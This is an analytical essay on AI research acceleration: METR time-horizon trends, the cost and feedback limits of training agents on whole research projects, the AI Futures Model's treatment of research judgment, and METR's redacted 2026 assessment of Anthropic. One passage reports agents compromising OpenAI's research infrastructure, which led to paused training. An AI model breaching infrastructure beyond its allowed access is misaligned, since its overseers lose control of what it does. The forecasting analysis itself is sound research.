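*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR first estimated that the horizon doubles every seven months. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* reports that METR's January 2026 revision of its task set shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. At that rate, the horizon grows about sevenfold a year.

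The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a METR confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving too few that it could not do. At 131 days per doubling, the interval spans about sixteen months of progress.

The recent pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post from early 2026, estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, but predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. While RL uses only a small share, a company can increase it many times over by moving GPUs from other work. After that, RL can grow only about as fast as the company's total computing power.

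METR's time horizons mostly describe well-specified work, because every task needs a human completion time and a way to tell success from failure, so someone has to fix the goal in advance. Lee points out that real tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, that goals change along the way, and that people may disagree about whether the result is good.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The new suite adds much longer tasks, whose human completion times are estimates, and some tasks that are more open-ended (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations,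 its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Why one data set can show fast and slow progress

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that figures from inside the companies contradict the steep curves. In Naam's analysis, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time is about 9 minutes at Google and, after an allowance for ambiguous or impossible requests, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart give a length 33 times OpenAI's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations imply.

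METR's curve shows why the choice of threshold matters so much. Fitting it to OpenAI's two published bands, and treating them as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives the following rough estimates:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task completed 50% of the time | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Length of task completed 80% of the time | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The task length at which agents succeed 50% of the time doubled about every five months, close to METR's rate, while the length for 80% success barely changed. The two diverged because success fell less steeply with task length in October (b was about 0.66) than in March (about 1.0). The 80% lengths are extrapolations far below the two bands, so the exact minutes mean little, but the October value is close to Naam's.

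Agents became able to do much longer tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. Unclear instructions may be part of the reason. If they cause one task in seven to fail, even a perfect agent cannot get far above 85%, and the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time will be short however able the model is. Naam's allowance is meant to correct for this, but any such correction is uncertain.

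The choice of human baseline may also explain part of the 33-fold difference from METR's benchmark. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the problem, and an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster. A tenfold speed difference would leave a factor of about three, which the messiness of real work could plausibly explain.

For a task with a good automatic check, the 50% figure is more relevant, since a company can run an agent several times and keep a successful attempt. Open-ended research has no such check partway through a project. An agent that misreads one experiment in five will often build on the mistake, so for this kind of work the slow progress at 80% matters more than the fast progress at 50%.

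### Is judgment improving too?

There is far less evidence about how fast judgment is improving. OpenAI's interviews with its researchers offer a crude comparison over time. They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, according to The Rundown AI. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports, however, that specialists in post-training and safety still attributed all the main ideas to people. The researchers still think they are better than agents at choosing which ideas to pursue, but one of them had "no confidence" that this would last.

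These are a few people's recollections of a handful of ideas, but they are some of the only evidence about ideas that went into a leading model. They suggest that agents' contributions start in pretraining, where a drop in loss quickly shows that an idea works.

Progress appears uneven across tests. GPT-5.5 closed 8% of the gap to the human record in Prime Intellect's speedrun test and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, closed 36%, but both were about 60% accurate at Taste-Bench's decision forks. This comparison is too limited to estimate the relative speeds of progress, because it covers only one pair of models from one company, the speedrun scores vary from run to run, and the two tests use different scales. In Epoch AI's card game, the ability to learn from practice was absent in July but clearly present in the best models by October.

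Higher scores on general benchmarks do not guarantee the quality an employer expects. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of general capabilities, met the organisation's standard for an employee.

Shadow evaluations would be the most direct way to measure progress on open-ended research, but a trend needs results from more than one date. The two questions in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* date from a single summer, and the rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol came too soon and changed too much of the set-up to count as a second measurement. Kirgis and colleagues planned repeats with newer models, which would provide a comparison. Each repeat would need new questions, because the original papers become public and later models can learn the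 answers. The difficulty will then vary between rounds, so a good result on two or three easy questions could look like rapid progress.

### What a training run on whole projects would take

Without a trend, one can still ask how quickly a company could train the missing abilities if it tried. Suppose that it wants to use RL on complete research projects like the ones in the Princeton test. It gives the model 8,000 attempts, each with $3,000 of model calls and six days. The calls cost

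8,000 × $3,000 = $24 million.

A leading AI company could easily afford this. In October, the median OpenAI researcher's agents used $2,400 a day, valued at list prices. At that rate, a thousand researchers' agents would use the same amount in ten days. GPUs for the experiments would cost extra, but running its own model would cost the company less than list price.

The six days are harder to get around. A company can run a whole batch of attempts in parallel, but the next batch has to wait until RL has updated the model with the results. If the company divides the 8,000 attempts into 50 batches of 160, the run takes

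50 × 6 days = 300 days.

More GPUs would make the batches larger but not faster. Fifty rounds of adjustment is also modest. Goel and colleagues trained their research planner for 100 steps before its scores became misleading, and 100 steps of six days each would take over a year and a half. The company could start new attempts before the previous batch finishes, but the model would then learn partly from an older version's attempts, which become less useful as the two versions diverge.

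Shorter attempts change the calculation substantially. The table uses an assumed rate of about $21 per agent-hour, so an attempt's cost falls in proportion to its length. That rate is close to the $22 per hour that Anthropic's agents cost in their work on weak-to-strong supervision.

| Length of each attempt | Time for 50 batches | Cost of 8,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Six days | 300 days | $24 million |
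| One day | 50 days | $4 million |
| One hour, as in Faraday's replications | About 2 days | $0.17 million |

One-day attempts would still include some of the most damaging mistakes, since both Princeton agents dropped most or all of their approaches within the first fourteen hours. But a day is too short to practise following instructions for a week, or to learn what to do when the fifth round of reviews is as bad as the first. To train those abilities, a company could save the state of a stalled project and start many one-day attempts from there. Each attempt would begin at the point where the Princeton agents needed a new approach.

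Attempts may also get shorter as agents take over more of the work. TechRadar reports that coding agents have cut the time OpenAI's researchers need to test experimental tools from several days to one day. But a training run on a GPU takes just as long when an agent launches it, so an attempt can't be shorter than the computing time it needs.

The supply of questions is another constraint. At 20 questions per batch, 50 batches use up 1,000 questions. Falck and colleagues' estimate of 36,000 replication tasks a year suggests that there are enough papers to draw on, but turning a paper into an open question without hinting at the answer takes care.

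### Learning from work that agents have already done

Training on recorded decisions avoids the wait because the attempts have already been made. Pan and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model on 195 forks in about two hours on one GPU. A much larger model would need more hardware, but training would still take hours or days.

Companies are quickly collecting suitable logs. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5. At that rate, a thousand researchers' agents would run for as many hours in 25 working days as the 8,000 six-day attempts in the example. Many of these sessions also contain researchers' corrections, which can serve as labels.

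These labels need sorting because an intervention may only clarify what the researcher wanted. A more serious limitation is that most of this work consists of small, well-defined jobs. An agent that spends the day monitoring training runs makes few decisions about which hypothesis to drop. People still make most of those decisions, often in unlogged conversations or in their heads.

Old logs also stop helping at some point, because they show the mistakes of earlier models, and a model that has learned to avoid those will make different ones. The fastest route would probably be to train first on past decisions and then on fewer, more resource-intensive attempts at new projects.

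### Unreliable and late feedback

So far the example assumes that something can score a finished project correctly. With a judge that picks the better of two attempts with probability p, the useful training signal shrinks to 2p − 1 of its full strength but the random variation does not, so the model needs roughly

1 / (2p − 1)²

times as many attempts to learn as much. At 77%, the accuracy of experienced researchers on the TASTE benchmark, this is about 3.4 times as many, or $82 million instead of $24 million. At 60%, the accuracy of the best model, it is 25 times as many, or $600 million. The company could run the additional attempts in parallel, so the project would still take 300 days. Better judges therefore save money more than time, provided that their errors are random.

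If human experts do the judging, the feedback also arrives later. In the study by Goel and colleagues, an expert took about 45 minutes to compare two short research plans. At that speed, 8,000 verdicts would take 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. A complete paper with its code takes much longer to assess than a plan. Collecting the verdicts could easily add a week to each batch, which would bring the total for the 50 batches to 650 days. An AI judge would remove this delay, and the company could have experts check a sample of the AI's verdicts.

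Some kinds of feedback take too long to arrive to be used this way. *TastyBench* counts citations over 15 months, and the effect of a new training method on the largest models may become clear only when the next such model is finished. A company can still train a judge to predict these outcomes from past examples, as Tong and colleagues did with citations, but the judge will reflect what succeeded a year or more ago.

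Base models will meanwhile keep changing. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, time horizons would double more than twice during a 300-day run, and the company would probably want to start again from a newer model. The questions, logs and judges would remain useful, but the new model would have to repeat the attempts. This favours short training runs and may be a reason to wait for general progress instead of training for research directly.

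### Whether practice in one field carries over

All these costs would matter much less if judgment learned in fast, cheap fields transferred to slow ones. Newsroom America, retelling an MIT Technology Review report, describes whether judgment transfers this way as the central question about the time-horizon results.

Earlier experiments found some transfer between fields. Training on medical research plans improved plans for machine learning, and a judge trained only on computer science papers got better at predicting citations in physics. But both experiments tested written ideas, so part of what transferred may be a way of writing or of reading abstracts. METR found that models remain weaker at judgment than at coding after several years of heavy RL on code, which suggests that training on checkable work transfers to judgment only partially at best.

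A company could test this for a few million dollars. It would train one copy of a model on thousands of one-day projects in fields with quick feedback, then compare it with a copy without that training on six-day projects in other fields. If the trained copy did even moderately better, most of the practice could be done in weeks.

### Security as a limit on practice

Agents that practise open-ended research need the freedom to run code, rent GPUs and search the web for days, which makes them harder to supervise than agents solving mathematics problems. After discovering on 20 July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments and paused RL for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. In August, early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities led to further restrictions.

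The following week, the number of GPUs assigned to experiments with Astra-class models fell by another 59%. The total amount of RL hardly changed, because researchers moved about 85% of that capacity to other models. Such restrictions may therefore slow RL training on a company's strongest models while training continues on weaker ones.

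## How the speed of improvement enters forecasts

If agents acquire research judgment in two years instead of five, AI progress as a whole could speed up a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how much of the research is held up by judgment. Amdahl's law gives a first estimate. If agents speed up 70% of the work a hundredfold, research as a whole runs about 3.3 times faster, and if they speed up 95%, it runs about 17 times faster. Making agents even faster at what they already do well adds almost nothing, since a thousandfold speedup of the 70% still gives about 3.3. If agents kept the hundredfold speedup and also did the other 30% twice as fast, the overall speedup would rise to about 6.4.

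This is the core of the bottleneck argument in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The law uses fixed percentages, so it can't account for extra experiments making up for weak judgment, but forecasting models can.

### From coding to experiments

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has a separate term for research judgment. The project, which also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, released the model in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a copy of the announcement with readers' comments, includes an outline of the equations by a reader who had gone through them with two of the developers. They form a loop:

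1. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. People and AI split the tasks between them, and the tasks that get the least labour hold back the rest.
2. Coding labour and computing power together determine experiment throughput, roughly the number of experiments a company can run.
3. Throughput multiplied by research judgment gives research effort.
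4. Research effort improves software efficiency, which gets harder to improve as it rises.
5. Software efficiency multiplied by training compute gives effective compute, which determines how good the next AI is at coding and at judgment.

The formula for throughput in the second step is

X = (α · C^ρ + (1 − α) · L^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where C is compute for experiments, L is coding labour, α sets how much compute matters, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. Amdahl's law is the special case in which ρ is −1, C is 1, L is the speedup s and α is the share of the work that stays slow. The AI Futures Model uses −0.155, which allows much more substitution. Before they enter the formula, compute is raised to the power 0.65 and labour to the power 0.5, because ten times as many GPUs or coders working in parallel achieve less than ten times as much.

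The project's 90% range for how much unlimited coding labour alone could speed up a company's progress is very wide, from 2 to 201 times today's rate. The table uses 20, the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to an α of about 0.63.

| Change from today | Experiment throughput |
|---|---|
| 10 times the coding labour | 1.5 times |
| 100 times the coding labour | 2.1 times |
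| 10,000 times the coding labour | 3.9 times |
| Unlimited coding labour | 20 times |
| 10 times the compute for experiments | 2.5 times |

Under these assumptions, ten times the compute helps more than a hundred times the coding labour. Agents that only write code would therefore speed up research only modestly for a long time. The formula still allows larger gains than Amdahl's law, which would cap the speedup at a factor of 1.6 with the same α.

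### Judgment as a multiplier

Judgment enters the model as the value a researcher gets from each experiment. Among people, it follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The median researcher has a value of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations higher, has 3.7. One standard deviation is therefore worth a factor of

3.7^(1/3.1) ≈ 1.5.

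The average researcher in this distribution has a value of about 1.09. If a company could replace its whole research staff with copies of an AI as good as the top researcher, it would get about 3.4 times as much from the same experiments. In the table's example, it would need more than 3,000 times as much coding labour for the same gain.

An AI's position on the human scale rises with the logarithm of effective compute:

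standard deviations above the median = k · log(effective compute) + constant.

Each tenfold increase in effective compute therefore adds the same number of standard deviations. As long as effective compute grows at a steady rate, the AI's position also rises steadily, and the number of years it takes to go from the median to the top is 3.1 standard deviations divided by the yearly gain. That is about three years at one standard deviation per year, and about one year at three per year.

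A company benefits more from later improvements in AI's judgment than from early ones. In the model, AI replaces the researchers it outperforms, and the company's judgment is the average after these replacements. Overtaking the weakest researchers raises this average only slightly, but once AI is better than nearly everyone, the average rises by about as much as the AI improves.

### From Automated Coder to Superhuman AI Researcher

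The developers divide the future into stages, and how fast judgment improves matters most in the second. This stage begins with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff. Using at most 5% of the company's compute, it would by itself be as productive as today's human coders are without AI. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose judgment matches what human researchers would have if all of them were as skilled as the best one. At that point the company no longer needs human researchers.

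The length of this stage depends partly on how good AI's judgment already is when coding is fully automated:

| Judgment at the start of the stage | Time at 1 standard deviation per year | Time at 3 per year |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | 3.1 years | 1.0 year |
| 1 standard deviation above | 2.1 years | 0.7 years |
| 2 standard deviations above | 1.1 years | 0.4 years |

A better research scaffold or training on decision forks could therefore shorten the stage, either by giving AI a head start or by making its judgment improve faster.

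Automated coding also shortens the stage, because running more experiments makes software efficiency improve faster. Suppose software and training compute have each contributed half of the growth in the logarithm of effective compute, and automated coding doubles the rate of the software half. The logarithm then grows 1.5 times as fast, and the climb from the median takes about two years instead of three. Software progress speeds up further as judgment improves, so the last part of the climb should go faster than the first.

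### When better judgment sustains its own progress

After that stage, the developers ask whether improvements in judgment alone could keep progress accelerating, with no additional compute and no further gains in coding. They call this a taste-only singularity. In the model, software efficiency S grows at the rate

research effort / S^β,

where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With training compute fixed, effective compute rises only through S. If each doubling of effective compute brings m doublings of judgment, research effort grows in proportion to S^m, and the growth rate of S is proportional to

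S^(m − β).

Growth speeds up if m is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller.

The developers' middle estimates are about 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m. At these values, each doubling of software efficiency makes further progress about 24% harder but improves judgment by only 19%. Each doubling of the research speedup therefore takes about 1.2 times as long as the one before (2^(β/m − 1)).

The threshold is close. If one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of about 1.5, the middle estimate of m means that AI's judgment rises by about 1.35 standard deviations for every tenfold increase in effective compute. The next table varies this number and keeps β at 0.315.

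| Gain in judgment per tenfold effective compute | Length of each doubling relative to the one before |
|---|---|
| 1.0 standard deviation | 1.65 |
| 1.2 | 1.35 |
| 1.35 (middle estimate) | 1.21 |
| 1.72 | 1.00 |
| 2.5 | 0.81 |

In the model, progress slows under the developers' middle estimate of how fast judgment improves with effective compute, but it would accelerate if judgment improved about 27% faster than that. Since every input is uncertain, the developers ran many simulations with different values. In 38% of them, better judgment alone was enough to accelerate progress, and in 17% each doubling took less than 0.7 times as long as the last.

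A single improvement to an agent would not be enough to cross this threshold. A new scaffold that added half a standard deviation to the judgment of any model using it would raise the constant in the formula, so agents would reach the top sooner, but m would stay the same. Only a method whose benefit grows with effective compute raises m. RL on research projects might be such a method if stronger models learn more from the same practice, but no training experiment so far has tested this at several scales.

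Very fast progress is also possible without a taste-only singularity, because companies keep adding compute and automated coding still helps a little. In the middle simulation, getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence takes five years. The developers define superintelligence as an AI that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

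### Expressing a gain as training compute

To compare a better scaffold with a larger training run, forecasters can ask how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues called this the compute-equivalent gain and used it to compare improvements that developers make after a model's main training, such as tools and better prompts.

The conversion needs an exchange rate between effective compute and ability. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* puts it at roughly 1 to 1.2 standard deviations of human ability within a profession for every tenfold increase, along with three times as many copies of the AI and 1.25 times the speed. This is a little below the 1.35 that the AI Futures Model implies for judgment. If training improves an agent's judgment by half a standard deviation, the equivalent increase in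 effective compute at 1.2 is

10^(0.5/1.2) ≈ 2.6 times.

Redwood Research estimates that effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year, so this gain would be worth about four months of ordinary progress.

The evidence for the exchange rate is rough. GPT-4 used perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5 and scored about one standard deviation higher on exams such as the LSAT and the GRE. OpenAI's o1 and o3 each scored about one standard deviation higher than the previous model in programming contests. Results from the game-playing program AlphaGo Zero suggest a higher rate, of 2 to 4. All of these tests have right answers or clear winners. METR found that models are weaker at judgment than at coding, which is a reason to expect a lower rate for open-ended research.

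A compute-equivalent gain also applies only to the test it was measured on. The model that Pan and colleagues trained on decision forks matched GLM-5.2 at choosing between two given directions. For that task only, the gain from training is worth the difference in effective compute between GLM-5.2 and the untrained model. Nobody has measured how human researchers vary on that test, so the gain cannot be expressed in the standard deviations that the AI Futures Model uses.

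### Forecasting from software efficiency

Other models have no separate term for judgment. Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model divides AI research into many tasks and estimates how much more effective compute it would take to get from an AI that can do 20% of them to one that can do them all. In this approach, judgment is among the last tasks to be automated.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start at the point where AI can already automate AI research. They estimate four quantities: the initial speedup of software progress, the returns to software research (r), the distance to the limits of software efficiency, and how much output is lost when many workers do research in parallel. Roughly, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research input doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency provides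 enough additional AI labour to make the next one faster, at least until the software nears its limits.

This approach has the advantage that r can be estimated from history, by comparing the yearly fall in the compute AI needs for the same performance with the amount of research behind it. Nobody has a comparable record of research judgment. But historical efficiency gains mix good ideas with hard work and more experiments, so they cannot show what happens if engineering becomes abundant while judgment stays scarce. In Davidson and Houlden's framework, the agents' weaknesses in the Princeton test mainly affect when the process starts, whereas in the AI Futures Model, the speed at which judgment improves also determines how fast the process moves afterwards.

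The AI Futures developers argue that their unit is more natural than that of Davidson and Houlden, who convert improvements in AI's abilities into a number of additional parallel workers. A thousand mediocre researchers may never choose the experiment that one excellent researcher would.

### Narrow and broad progress

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the feedback is already strong enough for progress to accelerate with no growth in human labour or compute. The answer depends on the product of three numbers:

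(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capabilities) × (response of capabilities to software efficiency) > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Software efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return to 1. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The index rises by about 6.5 points when compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), so they set the third number to 6.5. The condition then holds if one more point on the index, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

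The actual figure is estimated from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. The index rose by 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released when there was no clear evidence of any speedup, to Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. This is below the threshold, and the true rate is probably lower because the engineers probably overestimated their gain.

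Small changes to the inputs can reverse this result. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year. At that rate, with research inputs still tripling, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But if the engineers' true speedup was only twofold, the 9% estimate falls to about 4%. The 9% figure is also an average over more than a year, and the effect per point has probably been rising. Two of the coauthors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft (METR, 2026).

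The more lasting contribution is a distinction between narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, and broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones need to feed back into AI research for software efficiency to accelerate. An AI company's algorithms could therefore improve faster and faster, along with other work that is easy to check, such as mathematics and coding, while progress in messier fields stays slow. Reed (2026) similarly argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research would not be enough for superintelligence.

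Even the narrow loop can stall if agents speed up only part of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues give an example with two kinds of algorithm whose compute costs add up, so that overall efficiency A satisfies

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

If agents improve only the second kind, overall efficiency A can never exceed A₁. If both kinds cost the same at first, making the second a hundred times more efficient only about doubles overall efficiency, as Amdahl's law predicts. Some improvements also have a low ceiling. A program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast. The result is a "growth spurt" that ends when the improvable part makes up little of the remaining cost.

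A temporary speedup in progress is most likely in work that takes few resources to check, such as making a trained model run more efficiently. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that improves algorithms to a robot that helps with an apple harvest but so far picks only the low-hanging fruit. For progress to keep accelerating, agents would have to get better at the rest of the work, including designing new architectures, where checking an idea takes many resources.

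A spurt could still lead to broader progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system optimising for benchmarks might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples and updates its own weights while in use. This would address Timothy B. Lee's objection that today's models can't build up hunches during a project. Better AI can also bring in more revenue to pay for compute and data, which improves AI even without better research judgment. Cunningham and colleagues expect this larger loop to be slower.

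### Guesses, and judgment as a single number

The AI Futures Model's most obvious weakness is that it produces precise results from imprecise inputs. Its developers acknowledge that only some of the parameters are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses. The forecast time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence is especially sensitive to how fast AI's judgment improves. The developers estimated that rate from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures. They also had to guess how good AI's judgment will be when it can automate coding.

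The project's own revisions show how much such choices can matter. The developers had not realised that their earlier model assumed software progress never became harder. The model also contained a programming error that overstated the speedup from early AI systems. After they fixed these problems and made other changes, the expected date for full coding automation moved three to five years later. Most of this shift came from better modelling of automation, and less from new evidence about AI.

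The developers reply that the alternative is to make the same guesses without writing them down. A model at least shows which assumptions matter most, and anyone who disagrees can change the values on the project's website. The developers also adjust the results by hand. In December 2025, Eli Lifland moved the median date for the Automated Coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of data. Such adjustments are sensible, but they show that the forecasts depend on the forecasters' judgment as well as the equations.

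A harder objection is that research judgment may not be one quantity. In the model, an agent one standard deviation below the median gets about two thirds as much from each experiment, so it can catch up by running one and a half times as many. In the Princeton test, though, more experiments of the same quality probably wouldn't have saved the agents' papers. In *TasteVal*, where a score gave quick feedback, the best model did better than the best human experts. A single number for judgment would have to be low for the Princeton test and high for *TasteVal*.

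The model also makes judgment depend only on effective compute, whereas people acquire much of theirs by running experiments and seeing the results. If AI learns the same way, its judgment will improve faster as throughput rises, but will also become outdated as the field adopts new methods. In the Earthborne Rangers results, the newest AI models began to learn from practice, which suggests that experience within a project could become important too.

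The scale may also stop making sense far beyond human ability. The reader who outlined the equations doubted that an AI nine standard deviations above the median would have ideas 50 times as good, as the formula implies. Redwood Research also finds it plausible that returns diminish sharply just beyond the human range. The developers answered that the full model includes an upper limit on judgment, and that the formula is a good approximation near the human range. They based the second claim on a survey of 12 people, in which each standard deviation was worth about the same near the top as in the middle. They conceded that averaging over researchers may undervalue the few who set a company's direction, and that the model leaves out how people and AI might complement each other.

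### Bottlenecks outside the models

Forecasts can also go wrong because they leave out whatever turns out to be the slowest part of the work. Computing power is the best-understood candidate. The AI Futures Model includes compute for experiments, but compute may limit progress in another way if the best algorithms pay off only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capabilities equal

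min(A, T) · T,

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the company gets more compute. Excellent research judgment would then produce ideas that nobody could yet use.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, examine two objections of this kind, that training a new model takes months and that experiments use a lot of compute. They conclude that workarounds could still allow a runaway feedback loop. Lifland similarly argues that a company with vast amounts of AI labour could move to research directions that need less compute. This is plausible, but choosing those directions requires judgment that agents currently lack.

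Data could be another bottleneck. The AI Futures Model assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite the argument that most of what is called algorithmic progress has been progress in data, through better filtering and expensive examples for later stages of training. AI could help produce some of this data, although building RL environments is still one of the jobs OpenAI's agents do worst.

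Other bottlenecks may still be unnoticed. Besides RL environments, Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* mentions energy supply. Few people considered it important before companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. No model can include a parameter for something its developers have not thought of, so this argument always favours longer forecasts. But it doesn't indicate how much longer, and it would have applied equally to earlier periods in which AI progress did not slow down.

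Daniel Kokotajlo, another developer of the AI Futures Model, makes this last point in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. He argues that AI has overcome one supposed limit after another over the past ten years. He takes seriously two remaining limits, on learning continuously from experience and on learning from little data, but thinks AI research could accelerate dramatically before anyone solves them. Companies could train current kinds of models on far more varied and much longer tasks, update the weights regularly, and use what all their deployed agents have learned. Faster research would then help find better solutions.

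METR is less confident in either direction. Its note, by the economic model's two coauthors, lists possible bottlenecks in data, experiments and several kinds of compute, as well as the possibility that only narrow abilities improve. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues have not yet included research taste in their model, but list it among their next steps.

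## What the evidence of 2026 did to the forecasts

AI companies hold much of the data that could replace the guesses in these models. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic allowed METR to examine its research for eleven weeks, and OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text. The AI Futures Project then moved its forecast dates much earlier, though neither source had measured research judgment directly.

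### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, training compute, the amount of code merged and the money spent on agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. METR published the result on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR takes no payment for such work, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

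METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models "on well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. This is METR's main conclusion, as quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors).

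The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's earlier estimate, published with Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. METR's is higher because it includes unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Three of these models finished training between July and October. Zvi notes that the scores of the public models alone would also fit a single jump in the spring, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate.

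The result surprised many close observers. In its August risk report, Anthropic did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research (Benzinga, 2026). METR later read both the public and private versions of the report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's own team hadn't expected a large acceleration either. Ideas get harder to find and progress depends on compute, so doubling the pace should normally take much more of some other input.

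METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but considers this number very uncertain. It is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since.

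The staff surveys are the weakest part of this evidence. In informal polls, employees using the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these answers very little weight, because people had put little effort into them and a faster employee does not make the whole company equally faster. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had said that even a fourfold gain would require AI help to be worth as much as every technical employee doing four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking, and called this very unlikely.

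The closest evidence on research judgment comes from the interviews. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

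METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments and data, but not in the supply of good human judgment. It found no evidence that any of the four would block further progress within twelve months. It is not confident about this, because its view of them changed several times as more detailed information came in.

The estimate may be too high, because the index consists of tasks that are easy to check and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. A German translation of the assessment, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, adds that METR is unsure how far the acceleration extends to broader and less well-defined tasks. But the estimate may also be too low, because the index has sometimes understated how much a model's real-world impact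 grew. Scores also lag, as METR had pointed out in July, because the benefit of a research idea appears only once a model incorporates it.

### The redactions

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Under their agreement, METR could disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on it. McCandlish defended the cuts, saying that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

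Critics want much more of the report published. Zvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the full version. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

The redactions matter more for the two questions the forecasts depend on than for the growth estimate, which has a published confidence interval. Outsiders can hardly check the 80% figure or the finding on bottlenecks. Even full publication might not settle these questions, since researchers at METR and Anthropic are unsure how to interpret the evidence they have seen.

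### Whether faster coding could explain the doubling

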